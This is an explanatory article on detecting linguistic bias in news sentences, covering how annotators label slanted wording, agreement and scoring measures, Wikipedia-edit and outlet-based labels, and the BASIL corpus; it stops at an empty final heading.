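# Detecting linguistic bias in news sentences: how the labels are made, where they fail and what detectors learn from them

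## What linguistic bias is and how a detector learns it from labels

Linguistic bias in news is slant that a writer conveys through wording rather than through the choice of facts or stories. Two reporters can agree on everything that happened at a march, and one will still write "protesters" where the other writes "rioters". For more than a decade, computer scientists have been building programs, called detectors, that label a sentence as biased or not biased. Most detectors learn from sentences that people have already labeled. People often disagree about those labels, so the quality of a detector depends heavily on who did the labeling and how.

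*Enhancing Media Literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines linguistic bias as a choice of words that reinforces a stereotype or a particular view of an event, a group or a person. Each row below gives two wordings of the same fact.

| Plainer wording | Slanted wording | Source of the slant |
|---|---|---|
| Congress voted to keep the estate tax. | Congress voted to keep the death tax. | A second name for the same tax, with grimmer associations |
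| The minister said that the hospital had enough beds. | The minister claimed that the hospital had enough beds. | A verb that casts doubt on the speaker |
| The builder replaced the cottages with large houses. | The builder replaced the cottages with McMansions. | A mocking noun |

The loaded words in the table are examples from earlier research collected in *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023). Grammar can also bias a sentence that has no loaded words. "The gunmen shot the opposition leader" identifies the killers, while "The shooting killed the opposition leader" leaves them out. Some subjects have no neutral term in English. For example, "pro-life" and "anti-abortion" can describe the same campaigner, but each term favors one side.

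None of this makes a sentence false. The estate tax and the death tax are one tax. A report that gets the vote count wrong, on the other hand, is false even if every word in it is neutral. Linguistic bias also differs from selection bias, which arises when editors decide what to cover, and from coverage bias, which arises when one side of an issue gets more space than the other. An editor who runs ten stories on one candidate's debts and none on the rival's may never print a loaded word. (Informational bias, where a writer sways the reader with a tangential or speculative fact, can also come in neutral wording.)

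Political leaning is also distinct from linguistic bias. It usually describes an outlet, as when the rating company AllSides places newspapers on a scale from left to right. A left-leaning paper prints plenty of neutral sentences, and a slanted sentence about a footballer or a hospital may favour no party. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) separates the two by sorting 38 types of bias by linguistic and rhetorical technique, without ideological labels.

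Framing is a broader term than linguistic bias. To frame an event is to emphasize some aspects of it and leave others in the background, so that the reader arrives at one interpretation. For example, a strike can be presented as a dispute about wages or as a bad week for commuters. Writers can frame an event through their wording or their selection of facts. Researchers also use "framing bias" in a narrower sense, for subjective words tied to a point of view, which is one kind of linguistic bias.

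### From sentences to a trained model

To build a detector, a team first chooses sentences, usually from many outlets and on many topics, so that the model doesn't just learn to recognise one subject or newspaper. This choice also affects the base rate, which is the share of sentences labelled "biased". Most teams work with single sentences. Timo Spinde, who has co-written much of the research in this field, defends this practice by arguing that bias by word choice rarely depends on anything outside the sentence (Spinde (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias*). This is true of "McMansions" but less true of "aggressive", which can be an insult in one article and describe a tumour in another.

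Next the team writes guidelines with a definition, some examples and the question that annotators will answer. Some researchers have asked readers directly whether a text is biased, and others have asked indirectly. Spinde, Wu and colleagues had people rate on a six-point scale how much they agreed that a sentence was biased, then split the scale in two to get a yes or a no. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) found that people who work from different definitions of linguistic bias rate the same articles differently.

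Several people then judge each sentence, because any one annotator may be careless or partisan. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022) introduced BABE, a collection of 3,700 news sentences. Eight trained annotators judged each of 1,700 sentences, and five judged each of the other 2,000. Such work is expensive, and Spinde put the cost of BABE at more than 10,000 euros.

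The team combines the votes into one aggregated label, usually by majority, though other rules exist. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter et al., 2026), three researchers marked the biased words in short news statements. A word counted as biased if all three marked it, or if two did and the group reached consensus after discussion. All three agreed on 119 words, and they discussed another 97. Under any of these rules, the aggregated label doesn't show how the votes were split. With a majority vote, for example, a sentence that all five annotators called biased gets the same training label as one that only three of the five did.

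Now the training can start. The team takes a language model such as BERT, which its developers have already trained on a large body of unlabelled text, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the labelled sentences. For each sentence the model produces a number *p* between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the label is "biased". The label *y* is 1 for a biased sentence and 0 for any other. Over all *N* sentences, the binary cross-entropy loss is

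$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Only one of the two terms counts for each sentence. If the label is "biased", the sentence adds about 0.11 to the sum when *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal weights in the direction that lowers the loss, normally passing through the whole collection several times.

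The formula includes the labels but no separate measure of bias. For a group of sentences that the model cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest when *p* equals the share labelled "biased", regardless of why the annotators chose that label.

Finally, the team tests the model on sentences held out of training by comparing its flags with the labels. Those labels normally come from the same annotators and guidelines as the training labels. A good score therefore means that the detector can predict these annotators' verdicts on new sentences, and a mistake the annotators made consistently will not lower the score.

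### How far annotators agree

Seven agreements out of ten may sound like a decent result, but two people who guessed would also agree quite often. The usual correction is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect if the same labels had fallen on the sentences at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Annotators who systematically contradict each other end up below 0.

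Suppose two annotators judge ten sentences. Both call three biased, both call four unbiased, and they disagree on the remaining three, so *D*ₒ is 0.30. Of their twenty labels, nine are "biased" and eleven are "not biased". The chance that two labels drawn at random from the twenty differ is 2 × 9 × 11 / (20 × 19), or 0.52. Alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.52, about 0.42.

Alpha depends heavily on the mix of labels. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on six items out of ten, only one fewer than here, but alpha is 0.095. Fourteen of their twenty labels are zeros, so they would agree on between five and six items by chance.

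Annotators seldom reach a high alpha when they label biased wording. In Hinterreiter and colleagues' study, three researchers experienced in the task reached 0.47 on single words. The two most experienced reached 0.61, so practice seems to help. But alpha measures only whether annotators are interchangeable, so colleagues who have studied the same guidelines can agree and still miss the same bias.

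### How to score a detector

Take 100 held-out sentences, 40 of which carry the label "biased", and a detector that flags 50 of the 100.

| | Labelled biased | Labelled not biased |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 40 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are labeled biased, here 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of sentences labeled biased that the detector flags, here 30 out of 40, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. Many papers report a "macro" F1, the plain average of the F1 for biased sentences and the F1 for unbiased ones, which would be 0.70 here.

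F1 takes no account of the 40 sentences that the detector rightly left alone, and this can flatter a useless detector. One that flagged all 100 sentences would have a precision of 0.40, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells of the table. With *TP* for right flags, *FP* for wrong flags, *FN* for missed sentences and *TN* for sentences rightly left alone,

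$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. The detector in the table scores (1,200 − 200) / 2,449, or 0.41. For the detector that flags everything, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of sentences that are biased. The detector in the table catches three biased sentences in four and wrongly flags one unbiased sentence in three. If only 100 of 1,000 sentences are biased, the same rates produce 75 correct flags and 300 wrong ones, so precision falls to 0.20. A similar drop is likely when a detector is moved from a dataset rich in biased sentences to ordinary news, where they are rarer.

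### Why the labels are hard to get right

Bias comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no label requires a threshold. Hinterreiter and colleagues sorted fifteen statements into low, medium and high bias by their share of biased words, with thresholds at 10 and 30 per cent. When they moved the thresholds by a few percentage points, four of the fifteen statements changed category.

Annotators also apply a cutoff of this sort when they judge bias, and it varies from person to person. The same team asked 214 American readers to click on the biased words in a set of statements. On average, the researchers had also marked about three quarters of the words a reader clicked (precision 0.76), but readers found only about a third of the researchers' words (recall 0.32). Different cutoffs probably explain part of that gap. Some of the readers had earlier seen a gauge showing whether a statement's bias was low,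 medium or high. They later found more of the biased words than readers without any aid (recall 0.38 against 0.25) but were not clearly better at telling biased words from unbiased ones, so they had apparently learned how much to mark. Readers also conflated bias with emotion. A sentence about a funeral can be emotional without being slanted, but their ratings of the two correlated at 0.71.

Readers' politics can also affect how they judge bias. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Lebanon. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) through 5 (fair) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour). Pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and pro-Arab students 6.7. Students with neutral or mixed views did not supply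 a midpoint, as they averaged 3.8. The two partisan groups also disagreed about what the programmes had contained. Pro-Israeli viewers estimated that 57 per cent of the references to Israel were unfavourable, while pro-Arab viewers estimated 26 per cent. An instruction to be fair might not have closed the gap between them.

The effect is not universal. Vallone and colleagues had found no general pattern in ratings of articles about Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan after the 1980 election, but few of those participants felt strongly about either man. *Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News* cites a meta-analysis of 34 studies that found a moderate effect overall and a stronger one where people were more involved in the issue. Datasets of biased sentences tend to draw on issues that people are involved in.

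Readers judge openly slanted text less harshly when they agree with it. In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022) gave each of 985 Americans one slanted article on abortion or gun law. Both liberals and conservatives rated the article as less biased when it matched their politics. Highlighting the loaded phrases made readers see more bias in general but did not narrow the partisan gap. Hinterreiter and colleagues found that both groups were also worse at picking out biased words in statements they agreed with, although liberals rated such statements as more biased overall.

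*Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions* (Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz, 2022) reports two experiments, each with more than 800 participants, in which partisans saw bias in neutral coverage when it came from an outlet on the other side. This is a good reason to hide the source from annotators.

Readers can't settle whether a verb is loaded by looking it up, as they could with a disputed figure. All three of Hinterreiter and colleagues' annotators marked "grappling" as biased in a sentence about anti-abortion campaigners after an election, but a political reporter might well defend the word. The researchers concede that "no method can establish a fully objective gold standard".

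In their taxonomy, Spinde and colleagues argue that a rating of bias may reflect the rater more than the article, so its value depends on how representative the raters are. They found 123 datasets on media bias and related subjects, 45 of them on linguistic bias, in research published between January 2019 and May 2022. Only two of the 123 included the information about annotators' backgrounds needed to check how representative they were, and only 21 held more than 30,000 annotations. They recommend backing up ratings with criteria that do not depend on party, such as features of the language itself. Such criteria would help with "death tax", but it is harder to see how they would settle a case like "grappling".

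### Who would use a detector, and what a wrong flag can do

Readers could run a detector as a browser add-on that highlights loaded phrases as they read. Journalists and publishers could check drafts with one before publishing. Researchers want detectors because nobody can read and label the daily output of the press by hand.

Highlights make readers see more bias, so wrongly flagging a fair sentence is likely to do some damage, probably more to their trust in the sentence than to their willingness to share it. In Hinterreiter and colleagues' experiment, the more biased a statement seemed to readers, the less they trusted it (a correlation of −0.61) and, more weakly, the less willing they were to share it (−0.24). These are only correlations, and the evidence on sharing is mixed. The partisans Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz studied were hardly less willing to share news they thought biased.

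A display that understates bias can also mislead. Hinterreiter and colleagues tested a plain bar filled in proportion to the share of biased words. People who saw it perceived less bias than people who saw no display, perhaps because they took a bar only a third full as a sign that bias wasn't a problem.

Readers may also learn to judge bias from a detector's labels. In an experiment with 470 people, Spinde, Wu and colleagues showed some participants 23 sentences with a detector's labels, then had everyone judge 23 new sentences without labels. Across both sets of sentences, participants who had seen the detector's labels matched the expert verdicts better than a control group did. On the new sentences alone, their advantage was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.077), whereas participants who had seen human labels kept a clear advantage. If readers do learn from a detector what counts as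 bias, they will also learn its errors, but the evidence for a lasting effect is thin.

When a detector wrongly flags a sentence, a journalist who trusts it may replace an exact word with a vaguer one. For a researcher who counts flags over thousands of articles, scattered errors matter less than errors that cluster. For example, a detector that reacts to one newspaper's house style will make that newspaper look more biased than it is.

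## Labels without annotators: Wikipedia edits and outlet ratings

Trained annotators are expensive, so researchers have looked for people who already mark slanted wording, such as Wikipedia's editors. Under Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" rule, editors should avoid stating opinions as facts and prefer nonjudgmental language. An editor who finds a breach rewrites the sentence and often explains the change in a short comment containing "POV" or "NPOV". Wikipedia keeps all versions of its articles, so a program can search the comments for these terms, extract the sentence before and after the edit, and label the old version "biased" and the new one "neutral".

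Ratings of news outlets can supply labels with even less work, through a method called distant supervision. If AllSides rates a newspaper as partisan, a program can label all its headlines "biased" without anyone reading them.

### What editors change when they remove bias

Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, collected 7,464 Wikipedia articles whose neutrality editors had disputed. They kept edits that had a POV (point of view) comment and replaced at most five words with at most five others, excluding tiny corrections and link additions. This left 16,819 edits. They sorted a sample of 100 into framing bias (subjective or one-sided words) and epistemological bias (wording that makes a claim sound more or less certain than it should).

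| Class | Type of wording | Before the edit | After the edit | Edits in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | One-sided term | liberated (eastern Jerusalem) | captured | 38 |
| Framing | Intensifier | fantastic reproductions | accurate reproductions | 19 |
| Epistemological | Word that implies a further claim | murdered | killed | 25 |
| Epistemological | Verb of assertion | pointed out | said | 11 |
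| Epistemological | Hedge | a possibly higher standard | a higher standard | 4 |
| Epistemological | Verb that presupposes truth | revealed | indicated | 3 |

Epistemological bias is hard to detect from a single sentence. "Revealed" is fair when the finding is well established and slanted when it is in dispute, and the sentence alone rarely shows which is the case. The edits can also give the same verb conflicting labels. One editor replaced "pointed out" with "said", while another replaced "clearly states" with "points out", so "point out" is on the biased side of one pair and the neutral side of the other.

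Recasens and colleagues then built a classifier for a narrower task than detection. Given a sentence that an editor had corrected by changing one word, it tried to identify that word. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted clues, to estimate how likely each word was to be the one the editor had changed. The clues included the word's part of speech, its grammatical role, and whether it or a nearby word appeared in published lists of terms such as hedges and subjective words. The team also compiled a lexicon of 654 words that editors had repeatedly removed. It included "abortion" and "same-sex", which are common in disputed articles but hardly slanted in themselves. The lexicon barely improved the classifier, apparently because it fitted the training edits too closely.

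Recasens and colleagues tested their classifier on 230 new sentences. Its first choice was the editor's word 34 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for random guessing. They gave the same sentences to crowd workers, ten per sentence, and the workers' most popular choice was right 37 per cent of the time. The classifier nearly matched the crowd, though both did poorly. The scoring was strict, since only the word that one editor had changed counted as correct. In a sentence about Christians who "eschew orthodox theology", the editor had replaced "orthodox", so the classifier and the crowd were both marked wrong for picking "eschew", which is a defensible answer.

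### A larger collection of edits

In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) used the same idea to build the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. They started from 423,823 revisions made between 2004 and 2019 and dropped those that changed more than one sentence, rewrote more than half the words, or only fixed spelling, references or tables. This left 181,496 sentence pairs, including 55,503 in which the editor had changed a single word. They also collected 385,639 unedited sentences that were next to edited ones and counted them as neutral.

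They mainly wanted to build a program that rewrites biased sentences, but it needed a detector to find the biased word. On single-word edits, the detector (built on BERT) picked the word the editor had changed 76 per cent of the time, while crowd workers picked it 54 per cent of the time. The detector had an advantage because it had trained on more than 50,000 edits from the same community.

Others have since used the edits differently. Dadu (2020), in *Towards Detection of Subjective Bias using Contextualized Word Embeddings*, used the corpus to train models that judge whole sentences, and included edits of several words. *It's All Relative* (2023) introduced a dataset of paired versions of whole Wikipedia articles, labelled only by which version is more biased. This more cautious reading of an edit is probably better, because an editor who improves a sentence by removing one loaded word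 may leave another in place.

### Why an edit is weak evidence of bias

In *Detecting Biased Statements in Wikipedia*, Hube and Fetahu (2018) tried to build a detector for Wikipedia without using edits as labels. They took 1,000 sentences from Conservapedia, an encyclopaedia written from a conservative standpoint, where they expected slanted wording to be common. Crowd workers labelled the sentences, and 685 remained after the researchers removed doubtful cases and other kinds of bias. Their classifier relied partly on a lexicon of 9,742 words, expanded from 100 hand-picked words by adding others that appear in similar contexts. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.69 on the Conservapedia sentences. When they ran it on Wikipedia and checked 100 sentences it had flagged with high confidence, they judged 66 to be biased.

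In their next paper, *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, Hube and Fetahu (2018) went back to the edits and found 280,538 sentences that an editor had changed, moved or deleted with a POV comment. To check them, they asked crowd workers whether the wording of a random 5,000 was biased, meaning that the worker could think of a more neutral wording. The workers judged only 37 per cent of the sentences that received a usable label to be biased.

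The editors' comments explain part of this. One editor removed an accusation as irrelevant to the article, and another cut a passage because the same point already appeared in the section on criticism. Both objected to selection or emphasis, and the wording may have been fine. In another comment containing the tag, the editor only asked what was supposed to be "POV about this article".

Pryzant and colleagues, by contrast, checked 500 of their own pairs by hand and found that only 5.6 per cent were noise, such as an edit that corrected the name of a battle. But the two samples differ. Editors had deleted 46 per cent of Hube and Fetahu's sentences, and a deleted sentence can't form a pair, so the Wiki Neutrality Corpus leaves out many of the disputes over content. Anyone checking a pair also sees which words the editor changed, whereas the crowd workers saw a single sentence. Those workers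 barely agreed with each other (an alpha of 0.12), so the 37 per cent figure is rough too. It seems safe to say that a POV comment alone is not enough to label a sentence as biased, and that strict filtering helps a good deal.

The neutral labels are no more reliable. An editor who fixes one sentence isn't vouching for the next one, and may not have read it. Hube and Fetahu showed how much the choice of neutral sentences matters by training the same neural network three times, on the same 1,843 biased sentences but different neutral ones.

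| Source of the neutral sentences | F1 on held-out sentences | F1 on the "Abortion" article |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's high-quality "featured" articles | 0.809 | 0.702 |
| Featured articles, matched by type of subject | 0.800 | 0.675 |
| POV-tagged sentences that the crowd judged neutral | 0.705 | 0.662 |

The score in the last row is probably lower because the test is harder. Sentences from featured articles are polished, so a network can distinguish them from disputed sentences partly by writing quality. That difference no longer helps when the neutral sentences also come from disputes.

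The right-hand column comes from a separate trial on 100 sentences that editors had changed or deleted in the article on abortion. Crowd workers called 52 of them biased, so a detector that flagged every sentence would have scored an F1 of 0.68, about the same as the three networks. The networks were more accurate, though. They classified 64 to 68 per cent of the sentences correctly, against 52 per cent for flagging everything.

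### Labelling headlines by outlet

Wikipedia's editors are also correcting an encyclopaedia, where the writer is not supposed to have a voice at all. Labels based on outlets at least come from news. For *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, the researchers searched for headlines on contentious American issues. They labelled 45,605 headlines from partisan outlets "biased" and 83,143 from outlets with high journalistic standards "neutral". A model practised on these before its fine-tuning on BABE's human labels. (Practice of this kind is a form of pretraining.)

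The researchers assumed only that slanted words are more common in partisan outlets, not that every partisan headline is slanted. A made-up example shows why that could be enough to train a detector. Suppose 30 per cent of partisan headlines and 10 per cent of the others are slanted. Then about 40,000 of the 128,748 labels are wrong, almost a third. But 62 per cent of the slanted headlines are labelled "biased", compared with 30 per cent of the plain ones. A model that minimises its loss will therefore give slanted wording a higher probability of being labelled "biased", despite the errors.

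The same arithmetic shows the method's weakness. If a partisan outlet has a stylistic habit that no other outlet shares, 100 per cent of the headlines with that habit are labelled "biased". The habit then predicts the label better than slant does, so minimising the loss trains the model to use it.

Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*, had people judge the political leaning of individual articles. They warned that an article may not share its outlet's leaning, and that an outlet's leaning may vary by topic.

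### Models that recognise the newspaper

*Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (Chun, Choi and Kwon, 2025) tested whether models take this shortcut. They used 27,327 news articles, each labelled left, centre or right according to its outlet's AllSides rating, and trained six models to predict the label. The models were right 78 to 87 per cent of the time.

The team then retrained only the last layer of each model to identify the outlet that published an article. Accuracy ranged from 54 per cent to 78 per cent, so the models' internal representations contained a lot of information about the outlet. The models may not have used that information to predict political leaning, though, because a language model may encode an outlet's style whatever its developers train it to predict.

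The researchers had found phrases that identify an outlet, including "You can unsubscribe at any time" in Politico, "Mr." in the New York Times and the Washington Times, and double dashes at Fox News. In a further experiment, they put sentences containing such cues at the start of articles from outlets with a different leaning and counted how often the prediction changed. Stock sentences from Politico changed the predictions of RoBERTa (a variant of BERT trained on more text) 83 per cent of the time on average, but those from The Hill did so only 12 per cent of the time, so the effect depends heavily on the outlet. Still, a line about unsubscribing has no political content, so it should not have changed the predictions of a model that relied on such content.

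Chun and colleagues studied political leaning in whole articles, not linguistic bias. Headlines don't contain newsletter notices, so the headline collection would lack the worst cues in the article data. It would still contain punctuation, capital letters and favourite phrases, and no simple filter removes all of those. The researchers also designed a model to ignore source cues. In one version, stock sentences flipped no more than 6 per cent of predictions for any of the nine outlets tested, so developers who know to look for the problem may be able to fix most of it.

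### Noisy labels for practice, human labels for the test

People who use labels made without annotators usually defend them by saying that they should not be used to evaluate a detector. The BABE researchers wrote that their headlines were too noisy for evaluation and used them only for pretraining. Krieger, Spinde and colleagues (2022) also used the Wiki Neutrality Corpus only for pretraining in *A Domain-adaptive Pre-training Approach for Language Bias Detection in News*. They trained models to distinguish its biased sentences from its neutral ones, then fine-tuned them on BABE, and called the best model DA-RoBERTa. Both teams evaluated their models on BABE's human labels.

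| Labels used for practice before BABE | BERT, macro F1 | RoBERTa, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.789 | 0.799 |
| Headlines labelled by outlet | 0.804 | 0.799 |
| Wikipedia edits | 0.809 | 0.814 |

These gains are small. The headlines did not improve RoBERTa's score on the full dataset, but they raised it from 0.775 to 0.798 when the model had only 1,700 of BABE's sentences to learn from. Perhaps labels made without annotators help most when human labels are scarce. The Wikipedia edits helped both models, but the improvement for RoBERTa was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Krieger and colleagues did not test whether the edits were significantly better than the headlines.

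Training on Wikipedia may also cause errors on news. Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2025), in *To Bias or Not to Bias*, describe a neutral sentence about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the term "Democratic socialism" that DA-RoBERTa flagged as biased, and a sentence full of praise that it missed. They suggest that the Wikipedia training made the model react to political keywords and didn't prepare it for the superlatives used in news. This is plausible, but two sentences are weak evidence. Their own detector, a RoBERTa model without the Wikipedia stage, scored 0.926 on BABE. However, the BABE researchers had reported 0.799 for much the same method, so skipping Wikipedia can't explain the higher score. *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (2026) nevertheless repeats their explanation of DA-RoBERTa's errors as an established result.

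The defence doesn't apply to work that also takes its test sentences from Wikipedia edits. Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 errors made by their rewriting programs. In 42 per cent of them, the program had made a different change from the editor's, and four fifths of those changes were valid ways to neutralise the sentence.

The defence is much stronger for detectors tested on BABE, since a model can't score well there just by reproducing the errors in its practice labels. But the researchers picked the outlets for BABE with the same AllSides chart that they used for the headlines. If BABE's annotators found more bias in the partisan outlets, a detector that had learned to recognise those outlets would score higher on BABE too. A test on outlets in neither collection would show how much of the score comes from recognising outlets.

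## Labelling the kind of bias: BASIL and the longer lists of types

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a loaded word from a misleading fact in neutral wording. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) introduced BASIL, a collection of 300 news articles in which annotators marked lexical and informational bias separately. Lexical bias comes from how a writer phrases something, and an editor can remove it by rewording. Informational bias comes from tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers' opinion of someone in the news.

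The articles form 100 sets of three. Each set covers one event as reported by the New York Times, Fox News and HuffPost, and there are ten sets for each year from 2010 to 2019. The team picked 16 sets by hand, choosing prominent and polarising events. For the rest, a program matched similar political articles published within three days of each other, and an annotator chose the final sets from the matches.

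### Two kinds of bias, span by span

Three annotators worked on BASIL, two on each set of three articles. They read the articles in a set together, in random order and without the outlets' names. When a stretch of text (a span) seemed likely to change a reader's feelings about one of the main figures in the story, they recorded the type of bias, its target and its direction. They also recorded whether the bias was aimed at the target directly or through someone else, and whether the span was part of a quotation.

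| | Fox News on the 2012 vice-presidential debate | Fox News on Donald Trump's declaration of a border emergency | HuffPost on the same declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span | "a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions" | "despite his criticisms of former President Barack Obama for using executive action" | A sentence on the many Central American families who cross the border to seek asylum |
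| Type | Lexical | Informational | Informational |
| Target | Joe Biden | Donald Trump | Donald Trump |
| Direction | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Aim | Direct | Direct | Indirect |

Fan and colleagues print the first phrase only as an example of lexical bias, and the other labels in its column follow from their scheme. An editor could remove the sneer and keep the facts by writing that Biden smiled, laughed and often interrupted. The clause about Obama is plainly worded but implies that Trump is a hypocrite, and an editor could remove that implication only by cutting the clause. The HuffPost sentence doesn't mention Trump, and it counts against him only if the reader sympathises with the families and remembers that he wants a wall to keep them out.

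Because of the rewording test, BASIL's informational class contains plenty of opinionated language, and its lexical class is narrower than linguistic bias as most people would understand it. HuffPost called Raul Labrador, a candidate for House majority leader, "an ambitious, sometimes savvy politician". The annotators marked this as informational because no rewording would remove the opinion and keep the meaning, though many readers would call "savvy" a loaded word. When Michael Bloomberg said that Trump's business plan was "a disaster in the making", the annotators marked the quotation as informational bias too, since the reporter had only chosen to include it. Almost half of the informational spans (48.7 per cent) are in quotations.

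This helps to explain why 1,249 of the 1,727 spans the annotators marked were informational and only 478 were lexical. Van den Berg and Markert (2020), in *Context in Informational Bias Detection*, counted sentences instead of spans. Of 7,977 sentences, 1,221 contain informational bias and only 448 (5.6 per cent) contain lexical bias.

Fan and colleagues suggest that journalists consciously avoid loaded words but still let slanted information through. That may be right, but the annotators may also have missed some lexical bias. Van den Berg and Markert found strongly subjective words from a standard list in 2,415 BASIL sentences, and they suspect that this is a more realistic measure of the subjective language in the corpus. But subjective words aren't always slanted, so 2,415 is surely too high as a count of biased sentences.

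### Agreement on where the bias is

To compare two annotators, Fan and colleagues treated one annotator's spans as correct and scored the other's against them. The F1 was 0.34 for informational spans and 0.14 for lexical ones. The two annotators then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. Individual annotators scored 0.70 for informational spans and 0.56 for lexical ones against these labels. The rise was almost inevitable because each annotator had helped to write the final labels, though Fan and colleagues take it as evidence that the discussions worked.

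Annotators agreed much more on the details of a slanted passage than on whether it was slanted. Where two annotators had marked overlapping spans, they nearly always agreed on whom the passage helped or hurt. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in much the same way as Krippendorff's alpha and is read on the same scale, averaged 0.92 for the target and 0.84 for the direction.

Kappa was lower for the distinction between direct and indirect bias. One pair of annotators agreed on it 93.7 per cent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.12, because nearly all spans were direct.

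The discussions also revealed two common causes of dispute. Annotators sometimes marked a policy they disliked as bias. For example, a liberal might treat the mere fact that a politician supports an anti-abortion law as a negative portrayal. Annotators also disagreed about which details were relevant background and which were slanted asides. To decide, they checked the other two articles in the set and usually treated a detail as relevant if another outlet had included it. This rule is sensible, but it makes the label depend on which outlets are in the set. If all three repeat the same unfair aside, annotators will probably treat it as background.

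### Why the sentence alone is not enough

When Mike Huckabee announced he was running for president, HuffPost wrote: "He was the longest-serving Arkansas governor, from 1996 to 2007." BASIL's annotators marked this as informational bias in Huckabee's favour. Van den Berg and Markert point out that the same sentence could count against him in an article about older Republicans who have lost touch with younger voters. A model that receives only the sentence cannot distinguish the two cases.

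Fan and colleagues nevertheless tried BERT on single sentences, where it reached an F1 of 0.43 for informational bias and 0.31 for lexical bias. Informational bias was easier to detect even though it depends on context. One likely reason is that the model had almost three times as many examples of it. Another is that quotation marks are a useful clue and are visible in the sentence.

Van den Berg and Markert then tested whether different kinds of context would help. They first fixed a flaw in the earlier setup, which had put sentences from the same article in both the training and test data. When they kept each set of three articles on the same side of the split, RoBERTa's F1 on single sentences fell from 0.50 to 0.42.

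| What the model received | F1 for informational bias |
|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 0.422 |
| Blocks of 5 or 10 neighbouring sentences | 0.374 to 0.387 |
| The sentence and its whole article | 0.428 |
| The sentence and all three articles on the event | 0.441 |
| The same, with the outlet's name | 0.430 |

For the tests with whole articles, RoBERTa turned each sentence into a list of numbers. A second network combined these lists, in order, into a summary of each article, and a classifier used the summaries and the target sentence to label that sentence. Only adding rival outlets' coverage gave a statistically significant improvement, whether or not the outlet's name was also included. Adding neighbouring sentences made the results worse, probably because grouping sentences into blocks of five cut the number of training examples from about 6,400 to 1,650.

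The gain from rival coverage was small and came with more false alarms. Recall rose from 0.41 to 0.50, while precision fell from 0.43 to 0.40. Recall improved most outside quotations, where context should matter most, rising from 0.28 to 0.39, compared with 0.55 to 0.61 inside them. *Modeling Multi-level Context for Informational Bias Detection by Contrastive Learning* (2022) introduced a model that combines several levels of context and beat the earlier models on BASIL by a wide margin.

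Li, Yan and Dong (2026), in *HierBias*, offer a proof that context helps. It rests on an inequality from information theory:

$$H(y \mid s, C) \le H(y \mid s)$$

Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the label *y*, *s* is the sentence and *C* is the rest of the article. Adding *C* can't increase the average uncertainty, and reduces it unless *C* adds nothing relevant to the label. But the inequality describes the best possible classifier. A real model with little training data can get worse when given context, as van den Berg and Markert's model did with neighbouring sentences.

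Their experiment is also hard to interpret. HierBias reached an F1 of 0.853 on BABE, and this fell to 0.831 without the component that reads surrounding sentences. But BABE consists of separate sentences from many articles, and Li and colleagues don't explain which surrounding sentences the model read.

Annotators need context as much as models do. Lei and Huang (2024), in *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph*, found only two datasets, BASIL and BiasedSents, whose annotators judged sentences with the article in view. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) goes further by asking annotators to compare rival accounts. They saw a single fact beside two other accounts and marked it as biased, neutral or already covered by one of the others. The third option resembles the rule BASIL's annotators used to settle disputes.

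### From two types to thirty-eight

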